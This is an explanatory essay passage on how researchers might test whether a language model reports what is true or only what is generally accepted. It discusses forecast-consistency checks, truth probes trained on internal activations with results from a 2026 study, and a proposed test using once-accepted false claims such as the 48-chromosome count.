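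A model that reports whether a claim is generally accepted would make different mistakes. Consider the claims "An even number of people were alive when 2026 began" and "An odd number of people were alive when 2026 began". Each should get a probability of about 0.5. But nobody knows which is true, so neither is generally accepted, and this model would give both a probability near 0. Checking these probabilities wouldn't detect a model that reports a careful expert's opinion, since the expert would also say 0.5.

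Researchers use similar checks on AI models that forecast events, because the checks can be applied before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to both "The bank will fail by 2030" and "The bank will not fail by 2030". At those odds, a trader could spend 80 cents on two bets, one on each claim, that each pay a dollar if won, and be certain to collect a dollar. Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Consistency is useful evidence of quality, but a model that reports what people believe instead of what is true could also be perfectly consistent.

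### Looking for truth inside the model

Another possible test is a truth probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity as it processes statements labeled true or false. If the probe can sort new statements into true and false, the network probably represents something that distinguishes the two. A probe might show, for instance, that a Predictor internally separates gold from pyrite even though it gives the same answer for both.

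Such probes have not been dependable so far. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested 16 open language models on statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Some statements used invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so the models had no basis for judging them. Common types of probe failed to find a signal for truth that was reliable and carried over to other settings. In some settings, these probes did worse than asking the model directly.

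The models also didn't represent truth and falsehood as opposites, and they had a third signal for statements that were neither. Many probes measure a single scale from false to true, so they have no category for statements the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead combined separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither". Their method also examines each word of a statement, because a truth signal may not be at the end, where most probes measure it.

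Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also warn that probes learn from labels people assign, which may differ from what the model has learned. A probe trained on the miners' labels would learn to detect "gold or pyrite". Laboratory labels would fix this case, but most statements that researchers can confidently label as true are also generally accepted, such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France". A probe that separates them from false statements might therefore be detecting acceptance.

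A better test would use claims that were widely accepted but false. Developers could train a model only on records from before 1956, including chromosome counts, and then ask how many chromosomes a human cell has. A high probability for 48 wouldn't by itself show that the model had misread the question, because the evidence at the time might have favored that number, so the developers should also ask what a careful new count would find. If the model predicts 46 but still gives a probability of 0.99 to "Human cells have 48 chromosomes", it is probably reporting the view in the textbooks.
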